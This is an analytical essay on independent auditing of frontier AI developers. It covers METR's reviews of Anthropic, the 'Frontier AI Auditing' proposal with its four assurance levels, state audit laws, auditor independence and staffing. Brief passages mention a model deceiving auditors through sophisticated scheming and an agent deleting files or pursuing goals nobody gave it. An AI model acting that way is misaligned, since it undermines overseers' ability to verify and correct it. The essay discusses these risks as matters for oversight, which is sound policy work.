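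Giving an evaluator more access does not always give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and describe which important evidence it had to leave out.

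The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but adds that the models may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders have to rely largely on METR's judgement to know how close the models were to that threshold.

Hospitals also must trust notified bodies that have read confidential files, but those bodies answer to a public authority, and no authority appointed METR. Anthropic has compared METR's new role to that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Those examiners represent a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

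## A proposal for auditing developers of general-purpose models

METR could review Anthropic's risk report only because Anthropic agreed. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, proposed a system of deeper and more regular outside checks. The system would cover *frontier* developers, meaning companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to compare its practices with relevant standards.

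Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for such audits, as Fortune (2026) reported. AVERI's $7.5 million in funding comes partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Several co-authors work for organisations that could gain business or influence from the proposal. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce assess models, UL Solutions tests products, and AIUC runs the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents. These co-authors know how assessments work in practice, but some have a reason to prefer private auditors to government inspectors. Brundage is the corresponding author, and the others do not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper.

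### Why the audit covers the whole company

An audit can reach the right conclusion about one model and still mislead people about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- A company protects its public chatbot well but lets staff use an internal model with fewer safeguards, which the auditor never sees.
- The model stays the same after the test, but the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter.
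- A model refuses a harmful request in one chat but helps someone who splits the request across several.
- A company secures its public service but not the files that hold the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A thief could then run the model without any safeguards.

Auditors would examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They can find an undisclosed model through records of chip use, and learn from interviews that staff skip a written procedure. Existing certificates separate these checks, with ISO/IEC 42001 covering a company's processes and AIUC-1 covering a particular agent.

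The proposal covers four categories of risk:

1. *Intentional misuse*, such as a criminal using a model to carry out a cyberattack.
2. *Unintended behaviour*, such as an agent deleting important files or pursuing a goal nobody gave it.
3. *Information security*, such as the theft of a model's weights or users' data.
4. *Emergent social phenomena*, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

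Brundage and colleagues checked these categories against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The only incidents that did not fit involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. This suggests that the list describes past harm well, but it can't show that the list covers catastrophes that have not happened yet. The proposal deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

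### Four levels of assurance

Auditors would label each audit with one of four AI Assurance Levels. A higher level means the auditor has checked more and taken less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | A conclusion it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents, usually for some weeks | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
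| 2, moderate | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training records, full safety arguments and staff in several departments, for months | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's own tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and staff followed the release procedure |
| 3, high | All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff, for years | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
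| 4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or a flaw in well-studied cryptography | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to evade them |

Suppose a developer claims that it tests every model before its own staff use it. At level 1, the auditor reads the policy and asks whether the company follows it. At level 2, the auditor compares the policy with the records of some past models and interviews the people who approved them. At level 3, the auditor watches new models go into use and would probably notice an untested one. At level 4, the auditor should detect an untested model even if the company falsified its records.

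Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for every frontier developer. They counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's first sabotage report among the earliest examples. They proposed level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and thought it could be ready by mid-2026.

METR's work since then does not fit a single level. Its October review of Anthropic's misalignment claim involved no new tests, so it fell short of level 1 in that respect. But METR now has staff working inside Anthropic, which Brundage and colleagues suggest for the two highest levels.

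### Why the highest levels are not yet feasible

In January, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They thought that with prompt investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain.

The hardest problem is proving that a company has left nothing out. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or turn off a safety feature with a small change. Auditors could offer rewards to whistleblowers and keep accounts of how the company uses its chips.

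An invented example shows how much chip accounts could reveal. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A secret training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which Illinois law counts a model as frontier, would take

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

The company has 216 million chip-hours in total, so it would have to hide about a third of them. If the auditor could account for 97 per cent of chip use, a run of that size could not fit into the remaining 3 per cent. But retraining an existing model to ignore its safeguards can take far less computing, and could easily fit.

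Monitoring is also difficult because a company can change its systems at any time, and an auditor has to notice important changes without reopening the audit after every small update. The third difficulty is secrecy, because the records that would best prove a claim may also contain trade secrets or help an attacker.

Cryptography may eventually help with secrecy. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but the method still needs too much computing power for large models. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried running a test inside protected hardware that hides the model from the tester and the questions from the developer. They have done this only on small systems not in commercial use.

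A model might also try to deceive the auditor. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before models could undermine an audit through very sophisticated scheming. Eleven months have passed, so auditors can no longer rely on that estimate.

### Independence

The proposal includes familiar safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and keep audits separate from consultancy. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to observe a cooling-off period first. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for an auditor who asks for less access or agrees to publish less.

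Brundage and colleagues also want to move away from having audited companies pay their auditors. Insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry levy could fund the audits instead. They recommend none of these because there is little evidence on which works best, but they call for progress by the end of 2026. They would require outside payment only from level 3 upwards, so the two levels they recommend for now still allow a developer to choose and pay its auditor, as plants did in Gujarat's ordinary system.

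Governments would create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees financial auditors. It would set standards, accredit auditors and fine or exclude those who broke the rules. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as the engineering colleges repeated measurements in Gujarat. As a non-profit, it could pay more than a government agency. Several governments could appoint its board, with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries.

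This body is the most valuable part of the proposal at the lower levels, because it could catch a lenient auditor, even one paid by the developer. But it would need legal powers, and Brundage and colleagues expect it to take time to set up. Until then, their proposal relies on pressure from customers, investors and insurers.

### Few experts, many shareholders

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Many other experts own shares in frontier developers, often because they used to work for one. Many of these companies were private when the paper came out, so former employees could not easily sell their shares at short notice.

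Excluding everyone who owns shares in the audited company could leave too few auditors, so the proposal bars only lead auditors from owning them directly. Other team members must disclose their shares. A recent employee of the company could work as a specialist subcontractor with a narrow task.

Using a shareholder as a specialist subcontractor is a sensible compromise for a narrow task, such as checking how a company stores its weights. It works less well if the specialist is the only person who understands the evidence, because the lead auditor then has to accept a shareholder's judgement. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor could become a "front" for a subcontractor and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings. They also propose training academics, many of whom have the technical skills but no experience of auditing.

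### What the law offers

In December 2026, most legal provisions for outside audits of general-purpose models were voluntary or had not taken effect.

| Measure | What it provides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent outside evaluations of signatories' models | In use; signing is voluntary |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | A yearly independent audit of large developers | Law; audits start in 2028 |
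| California SB 813 | State recognition of private verifiers | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028; use is voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | A register of AI auditors | Law; register due by 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A study of how to license private verifiers | Enacted; no licensing yet |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside safety reviews of AI models | Proposed |
| California's Assure Act | Outside safety auditors inside major AI companies | Proposed |
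| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Voluntary declaration, signed in November 2026 |

The EU code requires outside evaluation only if a developer can find qualified assessors, so a shortage of assessors also weakens the requirement. Meta and Chinese developers had not signed the code when *Frontier AI Auditing* came out.

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Lawmakers in California and New York dropped similar clauses from their safety laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

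The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a competent third party every year to check whether they have followed the act. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

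The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, though the developer may require it to read the material on site without taking notes. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact their copy too.

California's SB 813 creates a role for *independent verification organisations*, private auditors that the state recognises as experts in AI risk. A state agency must write the criteria and decide when to suspend or remove an organisation. The law lets the assessed company pay its verifier at market rates, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*. Developers do not have to hire a verifier, but a court may consider an audit if someone sues over harm.

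From 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered people from auditing the controls a company needs to comply with state law, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. A voluntary review of a developer's risk claims, such as METR's, may not count as such an audit.

Virginia could consider a licensing bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. California's newest bill would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko (2026) in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

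According to The Next Web, six countries and ten companies, including France, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call, but it sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

### Which standard to audit against

Classification societies write the rules that shipowners must meet, whereas in Illinois each developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. The auditor checks whether the developer followed that framework, so a developer with a weak one could pass every year.

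A higher assurance level would not solve this, because it increases confidence in the auditor's conclusion without making the standard stricter. For example, a level 4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company had kept a commitment, even if the commitment was worthless.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards. Auditors could also compare a company with industry best practice, and governments could set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies work out how to stay below it. California's SB 813 would have had the state develop safety standards, but lawmakers removed those provisions in August 2026. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the change but still considers a state framework for verifiers premature.

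Even without a common standard, an audit can establish whether a developer does what it says. This helps customers who rely on the developer's promises, and it may discourage false claims. But the public can't learn from such an audit whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### False comfort and capture

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. A developer could advertise that it had passed an audit without mentioning that the auditor had examined only one model for three weeks. Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem, because the public expects them to rule out fraud but they promise only reasonable assurance.

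The assurance levels partly address this. Each report would state its level, its scope and the conditions under which its conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse if those conditions changed. This would help a careful buyer or regulator, but most people will probably see only the word "audited". Brundage and colleagues also oppose giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in return for a shallow audit.

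Companies could also shape the rules in their favour. California's law requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers' technical knowledge is useful, and competitors may notice when one company proposes a rule that suits its own product. But the companies share an interest in cheap and undemanding audits. The bill came from Fathom, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), and a Fathom employee co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. The proposal and the law are therefore not independent endorsements of private auditing, though this overlap does not show that anyone acted improperly.

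### Cost and speed

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. Testing alone can use up much of an audit's budget. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used about $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for.

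A $1 million audit would cost a company at the Illinois threshold 0.2 per cent of its revenue, so cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. The objection is stronger for a start-up, which might abandon a product to avoid the expense. Penalties may be too low because they are also small relative to large developers' revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), which is no more than a level 2 audit might cost.

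Speed is harder to deal with because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* A developer could release several models between annual audits in Illinois. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review major releases as they happen and use software to watch for smaller changes. This makes sense, but it depends partly on monitoring tools that still need development.

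### How much the existing staff could audit

A rough estimate of whether there are enough assessors for the lower levels can start with the seven companies whose safety policies Brundage and colleagues compared: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The estimate assumes that each company needs one level 2 audit a year and a level 1 audit of each of its *n* major releases.

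If an assessor costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, a $1 million level 2 audit represents about 3.3 years of one person's work. A level 1 audit at $450,000, the middle of its range, represents 1.5 years. Together, the seven companies would need

7 × (3.3 + 1.5*n*)

person-years of work each year. That comes to about 23 with no release audits, 34 with one per company and 65 with four.

METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff when the paper came out, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. If staff spent half their time on audits, the two organisations could supply 18 to 35 person-years. At best, that would cover the annual audits and a review of one release per company.

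The whole field could audit many more releases, about 12 per company, if it has 300 people who also spend half their time on audits. But more than 100 of those people work for the UK's AI Security Institute, and experts in biological weapons can't do the work of experts in computer security.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. It counts the entire cost of an audit as staff time, which overstates the number of people needed. It also uses the lowest price for level 2, which understates the number. The supply figures are almost a year old. Still, the result suggests that the field could audit the leading developers at the lower levels if assessors gave up some of their other work.

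Level 3 would need many more people. At $5 million per company, the seven audits would take about 117 person-years, more than three times what METR and Apollo could supply.

### Public inspectors instead

Governments could also inspect developers directly. A public inspector doesn't depend on the developer for business, and a legislature can give inspectors the power to demand evidence and stop a release. The United States already places government inspectors inside nuclear plants and its most important banks.

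Brundage and colleagues reply that governments struggle to recruit and retain enough experts and to keep up with the technology. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. Under their proposal, private auditors would do most of the auditing, while governments would set minimum requirements and punish negligent audits.

The proposal's own figures weaken the argument about expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which makes it larger than METR and Apollo Research combined. Evidently, a government can attract experts if it pays for them. The US equivalent has far fewer resources, which suggests that the obstacle there is partly political.

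The concern about power is more convincing. A government that buys a developer's models for its armed forces might not want to publish the models' faults, and a new administration could close an inspectorate or replace its staff. Private auditors would offer a second opinion, provided the developer could not silence them.

A public authority could also follow Gujarat's example by assigning private auditors to developers and repeating a sample of the auditors' tests. The authority would need fewer experts than if it inspected every developer itself. Neither Illinois nor California has adopted this arrangement.
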